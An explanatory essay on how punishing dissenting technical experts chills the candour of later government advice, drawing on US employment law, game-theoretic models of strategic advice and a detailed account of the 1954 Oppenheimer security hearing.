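# How punishing dissenting technical experts affects the honesty of later government advice

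## What counts as punishing an expert for dissent?

Governments depend on scientists and engineers to answer questions that the people in charge cannot judge on their own, such as whether a chemical is safe at a given dose, whether a rocket is ready to fly, or how fast an epidemic will spread. Some of the answers are unwelcome. Retaliation against an expert is a penalty that someone imposes because of what the expert said. It hurts the expert, but the larger worry is its effect on colleagues. Those who see an expert lose a post may become less willing to tell the government what they think, and later advice may get worse without anyone in charge noticing.

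Disputed cases include the 1954 security hearing of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the treatment of engineers on the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and the recent dismissal of whole advisory panels. The same question now arises for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Sociologists study such penalties as "suppression". *Scientists, censorship, and suppression* (Hess, 2024) describes this as what happens to scientists whose research conflicts with a powerful interest, and lists a "chilling effect" on other researchers among the aims of suppression. The penalties are fairly easy to document, but their effect on later advice is much harder to show.

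### How technical advice reaches a government

A government gets much of its advice from its own staff, such as the epidemiologist at a health agency or the toxicologist at a regulator. Most of what they tell their superiors is duty speech, meaning statements an employee makes as part of the job. They have a lot to lose because the government they advise also pays them. In the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, Congress listed twelve "personnel actions" that a federal employee can suffer. These include discipline such as dismissal or demotion, transfers, performance ratings, decisions about pay, orders for psychiatric testing, and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. Courts have repeatedly held that revoking a security clearance is not a personnel action in this sense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection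 Act (WPA)* (2024), though a scientist whose work is classified can hardly do the job without one.

Hess coded 44 American episodes between 1981 and 2016 in which scientists working on toxic chemicals or climate change faced suppression and fought it. Half involved government scientists. In 14 of the episodes, a government scientist blew the whistle, took a public position at odds with the agency or broke a new rule on public communication, and then faced demotion, dismissal or a hostile workplace. Ten of those ended in reinstatement or a financial settlement. One official who had supervised 150 people lost those duties and ended up in a small office; he sued, settled and left the government. Tenured professors more often faced bad press and demands for their records, and were less likely than others to face a threat to their jobs.

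Many federal scientists now have less protection than the people in that data set had. In June 2026 the White House moved about 8,000 federal posts to at-will employment, which an employer can end without showing cause and usually without appeal. *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists from civil servants* (Vergano, 2026) reported that the posts include epidemiologist, health scientist and toxicologist jobs. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, had prepared for the change with a rule in February. It argued that supervisors have great difficulty removing staff for misconduct or poor performance, and that agencies must be able to remove people who intentionally subvert presidential directives (OPM, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, staff in these posts must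 now take retaliation claims to their own agency instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel.

Punishment works differently for members of advisory panels, who are experts, mostly from outside government, whom an agency appoints to advise it. They usually have a career elsewhere, and the agency need not pay them, but they can lose their seat and the access and standing that come with it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, members "serve at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority" unless a statute or directive provides otherwise, and that authority alone decides how long they serve. The same rules require agency heads, who can remove members at will, to have procedures that keep the appointing authority from improperly influencing the advice.

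Engineers at private firms that build and test things for the government give their advice through an employer with its own interest in keeping the customer happy. An engineer who dissents can lose the job, a place on the project or a promotion. The firm can lose the contract, which gives its managers a reason to hold back bad news even if no official threatens anyone. The U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016) bars contractors from discharging, demoting or otherwise discriminating against an employee as a reprisal for certain disclosures. The federal Small Business Administration lists five kinds, including gross mismanagement of a contract and "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who merely thinks that a safety margin is thinner than the schedule assumes may have trouble fitting that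 concern into any of the five.

### Technical dissent, retaliation and candor

*Dissent in science* (Martin, 2014) defines dissent as "questioning or challenging an established idea, practice or policy". Technical dissent is narrower, covering only an expert's stated disagreement, on technical grounds, with a decision or the prevailing assessment. The disagreement counts even if the expert is wrong, but a doubt kept private does not, nor does a moral objection such as a physicist's view that a war is unjust.

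Technical dissent differs from whistleblowing in that the dissenter need not have uncovered any wrongdoing. Martin (1996), in *Critics of pesticides*, argued for distinguishing the two, and found "suppression of dissent" the more useful concept for attacks on experts who criticised pesticides. American law mostly follows the whistleblowing model. It protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger, but does not cover mere disagreement over policy. A modeller who tells her director that a forecast is too optimistic has probably disclosed nothing of the kind, but she has still dissented, and her director can punish her for it.

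From here on, retaliation requires both a penalty and a causal link to what the expert said. The penalty can be an omission. Congress wrote "take or fail to take" into the employment statute, so withholding a promotion can count as much as ordering a transfer. In 1989, Congress also replaced "as a reprisal for" with "because of", which shifts the focus of the causal test from the official's motive to the cause of the action. Retaliation is narrower than suppression, which for Hess includes criticism of a scientist's methods by researchers affiliated with an industry or ideology. A hostile review may be unfair, but criticism is also a normal part of scientific debate, so a review counts as retaliation here only if a penalty comes with it.

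Candor means telling the person who must decide what one believes and how confident one is. An engineer who puts the chance of failure at one in fifty is not being candid if he writes "remote", or if he writes "near certain" to get attention. Telling a friend the truth does not help if the person deciding never hears it. An expert who thinks the government is right and tells it so is also being candid. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of honesty, because staff who raise none may be frightened or may simply agree.

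### Some invented cases

Suppose a toxicologist tells her director that the proposed limit for a solvent is twice what the data support. The director reads her memo, weighs the cost of a stricter limit and keeps the proposal. He has overruled her but not punished her. Decisions depend on money, law and competing risks as well as toxicology, and asking for advice does not commit an official to following it.

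Now suppose she refuses to process applications under the new limit and the director suspends her. When Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, defended the February rule, he told reporters that employees are free to disagree with the president's priorities unless the disagreement leads them to "actively thwart or undermine the execution of those priorities", according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). By that standard, her suspension is not punishment for dissent, because she was suspended for refusing to do the work. If she had only repeated her objection at the next meeting, suspending her would be retaliation. But an impatient official could stretch the word "undermine" to cover the repeated objection too.

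Punishment for dissent is harder to identify when the expert has also done poor work. Suppose an agency dismisses an engineer who has twice issued calculations with serious errors and has also objected to the opening date of a bridge. The essay *Advice for dissident scholars* offers a "double standard test", which compares the dissenter's treatment with that of colleagues who have the same record but did not dissent. If engineers who made similar errors and kept quiet also kept their jobs, the errors look like a pretext. The board that hears federal employees' appeals makes much the same comparison. The result is only evidence, and the essay concedes that "there is never a final proof that suppression has occurred".

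It is hard to separate punishing a forecaster for her work from punishing her for what she said, because her forecasts are both. An agency can fairly judge her on her accuracy over many forecasts, but it is retaliating if it forgives errors that pleased the minister and punishes one that did not.

Removal over affiliation is based on who the expert is or what the expert owns. An agency that drops a hydrologist from a dam-safety panel because she holds shares in a dam builder is applying a conflict-of-interest rule. Rejecting a staff scientist for belonging to the wrong party is discrimination by affiliation, which the federal employment statute forbids for the posts it covers, but it is not a response to anything the scientist said. Removal over affiliation is harder to distinguish from punishment for dissent when an agency finds conflicts only among the members who signed a critical report.

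Declining to reappoint an adviser counts as retaliation when dissent was the cause, but an outsider will rarely be able to prove it. For example, a statistician might serve three years on a panel, write its only minority report, and not be reappointed. If every member leaves after three years, she has no grounds for complaint, since the federal rules encourage term limits. If the agency renewed the other nine members and let only her term lapse, this suggests retaliation, although the agency may have wanted a different specialism. The agency does not have to give her a reason, so there may be no document that settles the matter.

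Private employers can also punish experts for dissent. For example, a firm might move a propulsion engineer to another project a week after she tells the government's programme manager that the test data do not support the launch date. If the firm moved her because of the warning, this is retaliation, even if no official asked for it. She lost her place on the project for something she told the government, and the engineers who stay can see that.

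### From one penalty to worse advice

The claim that punishing one expert damages later advice describes a chain of events: someone punishes an expert for dissent, colleagues learn of it, they come to expect worse consequences for speaking up, they change what they report, and the decision-maker ends up knowing less. If any step doesn't happen, the harm goes no further, so evidence that an expert was punished is not enough to show that the decision-maker ended up less informed.

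To establish that an expert was punished for dissent, a researcher needs records of who decided what and when, and a comparison with similar people who kept quiet. To show that colleagues learned of the punishment, the researcher would want messages, press reports or testimony from the time. What colleagues believed matters more here than the truth, because a justified dismissal can frighten them if they read it as retaliation, and real retaliation may not if it looks like routine turnover.

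Researchers can ask people what penalty they expect for dissenting. In 1989 Senator Carl Levin, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, cited two surveys of federal employees in which the share who had kept quiet about government wrongdoing for fear of reprisal rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983. The surveys show that people give fear as a reason for silence, but they covered wrongdoing, not technical disagreement, and the figures do not connect the rise to any punishment the employees had seen. Better evidence would measure expectations before and after a known penalty, among people who heard of it and comparable people who did not.

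A chilling effect is a change in what people are willing to say after they see someone else punished. It works through self-censorship, which means withholding or softening one's views to avoid a penalty. To detect self-censorship, a researcher has to compare what an expert reported with what the expert believed, using private notes, early drafts, or anonymous assessments. Hess mentions that hostile records requests have made climate scientists at public universities careful about what they put in electronic records. These scientists changed their behaviour after attacks on others, but in email rather than in advice to a government. Punishment can also backfire. In 24 of Hess's 44 episodes, the scientist won supportive press coverage, which may have spread the dissent further than a quiet memo would have. However, Hess included only scientists who fought back, and he did not track what their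 colleagues did next.

Showing whether experts' silence affected the advice a decision-maker received requires a different sort of evidence. Researchers have to reconstruct what the decision-maker was told and compare it with what the experts knew. One frightened engineer's silence makes little difference if three others deliver the same warning, and it may make none if the decision-maker had already stopped listening.

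### Four ways for the advice to get worse

Most members of a ten-person panel advising on an ageing dam might privately put the chance of failure within a decade at one in fifty. If the agency dismisses an outspoken colleague, some of them may say nothing when the subject comes up. Others may write that failure is "unlikely under normal conditions", which is true but gives the minister almost no information. An attentive minister might notice the silence and ask about it, but softened wording is harder to catch because the minister has received an answer and has no reason to think it incomplete.

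Advice can also get worse without any adviser holding back. The members who care most about speaking plainly may resign or decline the next invitation, and the agency may replace them with people who always thought the dam was sound. This is a selection effect, a change in who gives advice. Even if the replacements say exactly what they believe, the minister hears less about the danger than before.

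Advice can change because experts stay silent or soften their wording, but also because experts leave or officials appoint agreeable ones. Surveys of people still in their posts tend to miss these changes in personnel because they don't reach experts who left or were never appointed. Officials can appoint agreeable experts without punishing anyone. Agency heads generally have the final say over who sits on a federal panel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Vergano reports that the administration introduced a political loyalty questionnaire for new federal hires in 2025, while Kupor denied that the later move to at-will posts would bring in a political "litmus test". Determining whether hiring or appointments have favored agreeable candidates would require the names and known views of both the people officials chose and those they passed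 over.

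## Why would fear of punishment make advice less informative?

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 dams, and 200 of them have a dangerous fault, but nobody knows which ones. The agency sends one expert to each dam, and the expert's reading is right 90% of the time, whether the dam is faulty or sound. Experts whose reading indicates a fault should warn the director, and the rest say nothing.

If every expert with a bad reading speaks up, the director receives 260 warnings. They cover 180 of the 200 faulty dams and also 80 of the 800 sound ones, because one reading in ten is wrong. A dam with a warning is therefore faulty with probability 180/260, or about 69%. The other 740 dams include only 20 faulty ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

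P(fault | no warning) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose the agency dismisses an expert over a warning, and in the next round half of the experts with bad readings keep quiet. That removes 130 warnings, 90 of them about faulty dams, and those dams join the ones the director has heard nothing about:

P(fault | no warning) = (0.02 + 0.09) / (0.74 + 0.13) = 0.11 / 0.87 ≈ 12.6%

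| | Dams with a warning | Faulty among them | Dams without a warning | Faulty among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every expert speaks | 260 | 180 (69%) | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Half of those with bad news keep quiet | 130 | 90 (69%) | 870 | 110 (12.6%) |

A warning is equally likely to be correct in both rows, because fear has removed the same proportion of correct and mistaken warnings. A director who follows up every warning can easily miss the damage, because the warnings will prove correct as often as before.

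A director who doesn't know that experts are afraid will still take silence to mean a 2.7% chance of a fault. He will expect about 24 faulty dams among the 870, when there are 110. A director who knows how many experts keep quiet will get the total right, but he still can't tell which dams are faulty. Even if only a tenth of the experts with bad news keep quiet, the chance of a fault when an expert is silent rises from 2.7% to 5%.

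The share of silent experts in the example is an assumption. Economists have built models in which advisers choose how much to reveal. Three of the best-known models help explain the effects of punishment, although none is about dismissal.

### Advisers who want a different decision

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not, and who would like a somewhat different decision. No message carries a penalty in itself, and the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says, so economists call this "cheap talk". Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a standard version in which the adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants an action equal to that number. The adviser wants an action higher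 by a fixed amount, called the bias, and both know its size.

In this example, the number is how safe a dam is, and the action is how full the director lets the reservoir get. The adviser wants the reservoir fuller than the dam's safety warrants, perhaps because the director punishes people whose reports force him to drain it. The bias is 0.12.

An adviser can't credibly report exact numbers in this setting. If the director believed every number, an adviser who saw 0.50 would report 0.62. The director would learn to subtract 0.12, the adviser would add more to compensate, and so on.

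Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says "unsafe" for anything below 0.26 and "safe" for anything above it. The director can't tell where in the range the dam falls, so he fills the reservoir to the middle of that range, either 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is halfway between those two levels, and so doesn't mind which word to use. An adviser who sees a lower number prefers the result of saying "unsafe", and one who sees a higher number prefers the result of saying "safe". Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, a situation economists call an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the adviser reveals only which interval the number lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

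The number of usable reports falls quickly as the bias grows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of AI language models, gives the intervals for several values:

| Bias | Number of distinct reports | Share of the scale covered by the "safest" report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 49% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 65% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 74% |

Each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Once the bias reaches 0.25, there is no room for a second interval, so the adviser's words carry no information. The widest interval is at the end of the scale that the adviser favours. When advisers have a reason to make dams look safe, "unsafe" is therefore fairly precise, but "safe" could describe a dam in almost any condition.

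If fear of punishment pulls an adviser's preferences away from what the facts warrant, it acts like a larger bias, and the model predicts vaguer advice. In the model, false reports don't fool the director, because he knows the bias and allows for it. The intervals in the table are a best case because, as Blume and colleagues explain, there is always another equilibrium, called "babbling", in which the director ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything useful.

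Crawford and Sobel's model does not fully capture punishment. Its adviser cares only about what the decision-maker does, but an expert can lose a post for writing a memo even if the director ignored it. The model also has a single adviser who speaks once, so the adviser has no reputation to protect and no colleague who could contradict the report.

### Subordinates paid to agree

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, asked why employees tell their supervisors what the supervisors already think. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and asks an employee for another, which will be more accurate if the employee works harder. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close the employee's figure comes to his own. He therefore rewards closeness, which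 gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks, even if the boss isn't vain.

For example, an engineer's survey might show that a dam must withstand a nine-metre flood, but she has heard that the director expects six metres, so she reports seven and a half. The director can't tell whether the survey gave that figure or whether she lowered a higher one to bring it closer to his. If he treats her report as independent support for a low figure, he is partly counting his own opinion twice.

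Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, because the honesty it preserves outweighs the effort it loses. Government salaries that don't depend on the boss's opinion protect honesty in a similar way, with the same drawback. The Office of Personnel Management argues for at-will posts on the grounds that supervisors struggle to remove poor performers, which is a concern about lost effort.

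In Prendergast's model, the penalty for disagreeing is lower pay. A dismissal is a much larger penalty, and it also reveals the director's opinion to employees who had only guessed at it, so they now know which way to shade their reports.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off between hard work and honesty. They showed that under a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the employee will both work hard and report truthfully. This result offers little reassurance about an agency that does reward agreement.

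Fear of punishment should distort advice more when the truth comes out slowly or never. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modelled employees competing for promotion and found that they become yes-men when the supervisor's opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. A rain forecast can be checked by the next evening, but an engineer who gives a dam a one-in-fifty chance of failing within a decade may never be proved right, even if the figure is perfect. In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Block (2001) argued that yes-men are mainly a government problem, because a firm full of them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while an agency faces little or no such check. Block argued this from principle, and it would take a comparison of firms and agencies to support the claim.

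According to the post on Overcoming Bias, a boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the reports are in, but real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. One explanation the post offers is that their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. An agency director who answers to a minister is in much the same position. He may want agreement from his experts even if he would privately like to know the truth.

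### Unbiased advisers who fear looking biased

Both models so far give the adviser a selfish motive. Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that advice can fail even when the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. Recommending better relations would make the analyst look soft, and officials would then discount the analyst's advice on everything else.

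The model has two rounds. In each, a minister decides how much to spend on repairing a dam, which is equally likely to be faulty or sound. An adviser gets a reading that is usually right, and either warns the minister or doesn't. The minister thinks the adviser is probably honest and shares his aims, but she may be biased and want as much spending as possible, whatever her reading. After the minister decides, everyone learns whether the dam was faulty, and the minister revises his opinion of the adviser. Then they face a new dam.

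In the last round, advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, so the honest adviser reports her reading and the biased one always warns. The minister gives more weight to warnings from advisers he trusts more, so both kinds of adviser want to have his trust when that round begins.

In the first round, the biased adviser must be warning more often than the honest one. If she weren't, a warning wouldn't harm anyone's reputation, and she would warn every time. So a warning always counts as some evidence of bias. Suppose the minister starts out 80% sure that the adviser is honest, readings are right 90% of the time, an honest adviser tells the truth and a biased one always warns. His trust after a warning that proves correct is:

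P(honest | correct warning) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.72 / 0.92 ≈ 78%

If the adviser warns that the dam is faulty and is right, the decision-maker trusts her slightly less than before. If the warning proves wrong, his trust falls to 29%. If she gives no warning, it rises to 100%, even if the dam turns out to be faulty, because a biased adviser would always have warned him. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but Morris proved that warnings lower trust, and the absence of a warning raises it, in every equilibrium where the adviser's words carry any information.

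An honest adviser whose reading warrants a warning must then choose between improving the current decision by giving it and gaining influence over the later one by withholding it. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough, the first round conveys no information. When honest advisers withhold some warnings, the absence of a warning becomes less informative to the minister, so withholding the next one does less harm to his current decision and is more tempting. Warnings also look more suspicious, and eventually even the biased adviser stops giving them, which leaves honest advisers unable to prove their honesty, however much they want to.

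With the numbers above, and a biased adviser who cares equally about both rounds, Morris's formulas imply that the honest adviser tells the truth unless the later decision matters about 40 times as much as the current one. So wanting to be heard in future is a fairly weak reason to mislead a minister about a dangerous dam. But Morris's first-round results hold whatever the reason for caring about reputation, and Morris mentions promotion and rehiring. An adviser who could lose her career has much more at stake than her influence over the next decision. If a minister dismisses a critic as an enemy of the project, the remaining experts also learn that he takes warnings as a sign of disloyalty.

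A biased adviser who wants to seem honest will sometimes hold back a false alarm, and the minister may learn whom to trust. These gains can be larger or smaller than the loss from honest advisers who keep quiet, so Morris didn't conclude that decision-makers should ignore bias. The result also depends on the suspected bias being in one known direction. If the minister thought an adviser was as likely to be biased for dams as against them, and there were only two possible readings, an honest adviser could safely report hers.

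### Why honest reassurance loses value

Fear also damages the advice of experts who have no bad news to report. In the example of the 1,000 dams, suppose it is worth draining a reservoir whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. If every expert with bad news reports it, the director drains the 260 reservoirs with warnings and leaves the other 740 full. If half of those experts keep quiet and he knows it, each dam without a warning has a 12.6% chance of a fault, so he drains all 1,000 reservoirs. He would have done the same without any experts, since the chance was 20% to begin with. Most of the silent experts had good readings and did what the agency asked, but their advice is now worthless to him. With these numbers, it becomes worthless once about 35% of the bad news goes unreported.

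This can happen even when no expert is afraid. If everyone with a bad reading speaks up but the director believes that half of them don't, he will still take an expert's silence to mean a 12.6% chance that the dam is unsound, when the true figure is 2.7%. He will then drain 720 sound reservoirs. Saying "the dam is safe" more firmly won't help, because a frightened expert could say it just as firmly. Morris makes this point about a social scientist advising on affirmative action. If listeners think that fear of seeming racist would lead her to recommend the policy whatever she believed, they won't believe her when she sincerely supports it.

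People who hear about a dismissal but can't see the readings, such as residents below the dam or the next minister, are the most likely to stop trusting reassurances. The official who punished the critic may go on assuming that silence means a dam is safe. In the example, he leaves 110 faulty dams full, and the residents distrust 760 sound ones.

Evidence that people can check makes reassurance more credible. Morris's result applies to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgement, and changes if the adviser can later prove what she saw. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older family of models in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. An engineer who says a wall is sound can show dated photographs of it. If she has photographs and won't show them, the director has reason to ask why. But much technical advice is a judgement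 about incomplete data, and the adviser may have no such evidence to show.

### Pride, outside reputation and second opinions

In the basic versions of all three models, advisers say whatever serves them and face no direct penalty for lying. Real engineers often take pride in accurate work and dislike signing a false statement. Morris found that honest advice was more likely to survive when the adviser liked telling the truth for its own sake, because that motive didn't weaken as the minister stopped listening. Such pride probably makes experts less likely to lie outright than to stay silent or use vague wording, since neither requires them to write anything false.

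Panel members and other advisers with careers outside government also care what their peers think, which gives them some protection against a minister's displeasure but doesn't guarantee honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) analysed an expert who wants only to be seen as well informed, and found that she typically does not want to report her assessment truthfully. In other models of this kind, experts slant their reports towards what the listener already believes, a pattern known as reputational herding. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* described the opposite pattern, in which people defy instructions so that others will think they are talented. An expert who objects in order to look clever isn't necessarily being candid either. However, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) cites work by Klein and Mylovanov in which the long-run rewards of a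 career can offset the temptation to play safe today.

A decision-maker can also seek a second opinion. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a listener who chooses between two speakers, and finds that this choice can undo reputational herding. Second opinions also help against fear. If an expert with bad news keeps quiet half the time, a director who relies on her alone learns of roughly 45% of the faulty dams. If he sends four such experts to each dam, and their mistakes and silences are independent, he learns of roughly 91%, about as many as a single fearless expert would have caught. But false alarms also increase, from 10% of sound dams with the fearless expert to about 19% with the four.

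But experts who watched the same dismissal are unlikely to decide independently whether to speak. In the extreme case, there is an even chance that all four speak or all four keep quiet. The director then learns of at most half of the faulty dams, however many experts he sends.

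## What did the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing do to scientific advice?

In June 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous American physicist, lost his access to atomic secrets. He had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The committee had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The charges against Oppenheimer included his part in that advice, his ties to Communists and a false story he had told about a Soviet attempt to get secrets. The officials who judged him disagreed about which of these mattered, so the case is a less clear example of punished dissent than its reputation suggests.

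### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort to develop the "super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen, producing a far larger explosion. Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the super within five years. But only a full test could show whether a design worked, and it might take many tests to find one that did. There would be no upper limit to a working super's power, because engineers could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The members could not tell whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs. They did not object to nuclear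 weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the commission to look into producing more bomb material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons.

In 1949, the members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed over how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and to make its own commitment depend on the Soviet reply.

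The doubts about feasibility and cost were technical dissent, while the talk of genocide was a moral objection, which the commission had invited by asking what the country should do as well as what it could do. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. A year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a more promising design, and Oppenheimer supported it. Teller testified that Oppenheimer had said he would never have opposed the bomb if someone had suggested such a design at the start. So his opposition responded to technical evidence, despite the moral language of 1949. Much later, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

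### The charges of December 1953

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of the hearing transcript, traces the case to a letter sent to the FBI in November 1953. In it William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower secretly cut Oppenheimer off from classified information on 3 December. Polenberg argues that the administration acted mainly out of fear that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack it for doing nothing. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had his own reasons. He had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, and *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022) traces his animosity to a 1949 session of Congress. Strauss had argued there against exporting radioactive isotopes, and Oppenheimer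 ranked their importance somewhere between electronic devices and vitamins.

The letter of charges that Oppenheimer received on 23 December had 24 items, and the first 23 mainly concerned his Communist connections. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (not Polenberg's book of the same title) reproduces the last item. That item accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and of continuing to do so after Truman's order. It also accused him of sending the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and of persuading other scientists not to work on it.

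The commission could have dropped Oppenheimer without a hearing. His clearance was due to expire at the end of June 1954, and his lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, suggested restoring it until then and not calling on him. Strauss and the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, refused. Rabi made much the same point about consultants at the hearing, saying "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". An official cited in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* thought this impractical, because Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer its reports and other scientists still needed to know whether they could discuss secret work with him. Letting his clearance expire would also have ended his access, but only a hearing would produce a public judgement of him for other advisers to read.

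Oppenheimer could also have resigned. He refused, on the grounds that resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

### How the judges weighed his advice

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May before a board made up of university president Gordon Gray, businessman Thomas Morgan and chemist Ward Evans. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, told the board that it had made a serious mistake in accepting the charges as written, since people could read them as putting a man on trial because he "had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". He said the board should have insisted on new charges that ruled out this reading. Like Oppenheimer, Bush had given unwelcome advice about the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 he had urged the Secretary of State to postpone its first test, partly to leave room for an agreement with the Soviet Union to hold no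 more tests.

Gray and Morgan recommended against restoring the clearance, and Evans dissented. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that its members had voted four to one against restoring it. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, dissented.

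| | Hydrogen bomb | Associations and truthfulness | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan | One of four decisive reasons | The other three reasons | Deny |
| Evans | He did not hinder the bomb | Mostly old news, and his judgement had improved | Restore |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | He was entitled to his opinion | Defects of character and imprudent friendships | Deny |
| Murray | No ground for denial | He disobeyed security rules and so was disloyal | Deny |
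| Smyth | The evidence does not support the charges | One inexcusable lie, otherwise thin | Restore |

Gray and Morgan found Oppenheimer to be a loyal citizen with an "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", but they gave four reasons for refusing him a security clearance: his disregard for security requirements, his susceptibility to influence, his "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen-bomb programme, and a lack of candor in his testimony. They accepted that he had not worked against the bomb project after Truman's order, but objected that he had not shown "enthusiastic support" for it or let other scientists know that he had dropped his opposition. In a passage quoted in Time's *The Atom*, they wrote that his attitude had undoubtedly hurt the recruitment of scientists.

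The two men also wrote that "no man should be tried for the expression of his opinions". They tried to separate Oppenheimer's opinions from his influence, and worried that he had left the role of scientific adviser to press convictions that were not purely technical. It is hard for an adviser to stay within that role when the government has asked whether it should build a weapon. Under the demand for enthusiasm, even an adviser who objected when asked, lost the argument and cooperated with the decision could fall short because he didn't praise it. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might one day weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program".

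Evans accepted nearly all the facts in the letter of charges. But the commission had known most of them when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and Evans thought he was less of a risk in 1954 than he had been then. If Oppenheimer's views had kept anyone from working on the hydrogen bomb, Evans wrote, it was because scientists respected his mind, and there was nothing subversive about that. According to Polenberg, the first draft of Evans's dissent was so poorly written that Gray asked Roger Robb, the lawyer who had presented the case against Oppenheimer, to help rewrite it. Polenberg suggests that this may be why the dissent left some of the majority's main arguments unanswered.

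The commission's majority dropped the issue of enthusiasm. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) wrote that Oppenheimer "was, of course, entitled to his opinion" in the 1949 debate, and that neither it nor the board had attached importance to his opinions in that debate. The claim about the board is hard to reconcile with the third of the board's four reasons, even if one accepts its distinction between opinions and conduct.

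The majority relied instead on what it considered falsehoods and bad associations. The most serious episode dated from the war, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, sounded Oppenheimer out about passing technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited eight months to report the approach, withheld Chevalier's name for almost four more, and told a security officer an invented story in which there had been three approaches. In 1954 he admitted under oath that he had lied. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. A commission with no interest in the hydrogen bomb might have objected to this conduct, none of which was dissent.

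One of the majority's six examples of falsehood did concern Oppenheimer's advice. He had testified that the committee was "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, and that he had not heard from the absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Robb then produced a letter Seaborg had written before the meeting, which deplored the prospect of the super but said he had "been unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" build it. The committee's report mentioned Seaborg's absence but not his view, which a fully candid report would have included. In his dissent in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) replied that Oppenheimer had left the letter in files he handed over to the commission, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted to suppress it. Seaborg had described his thoughts as tentative, and he raised no objection when the committee reviewed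 its advice that December.

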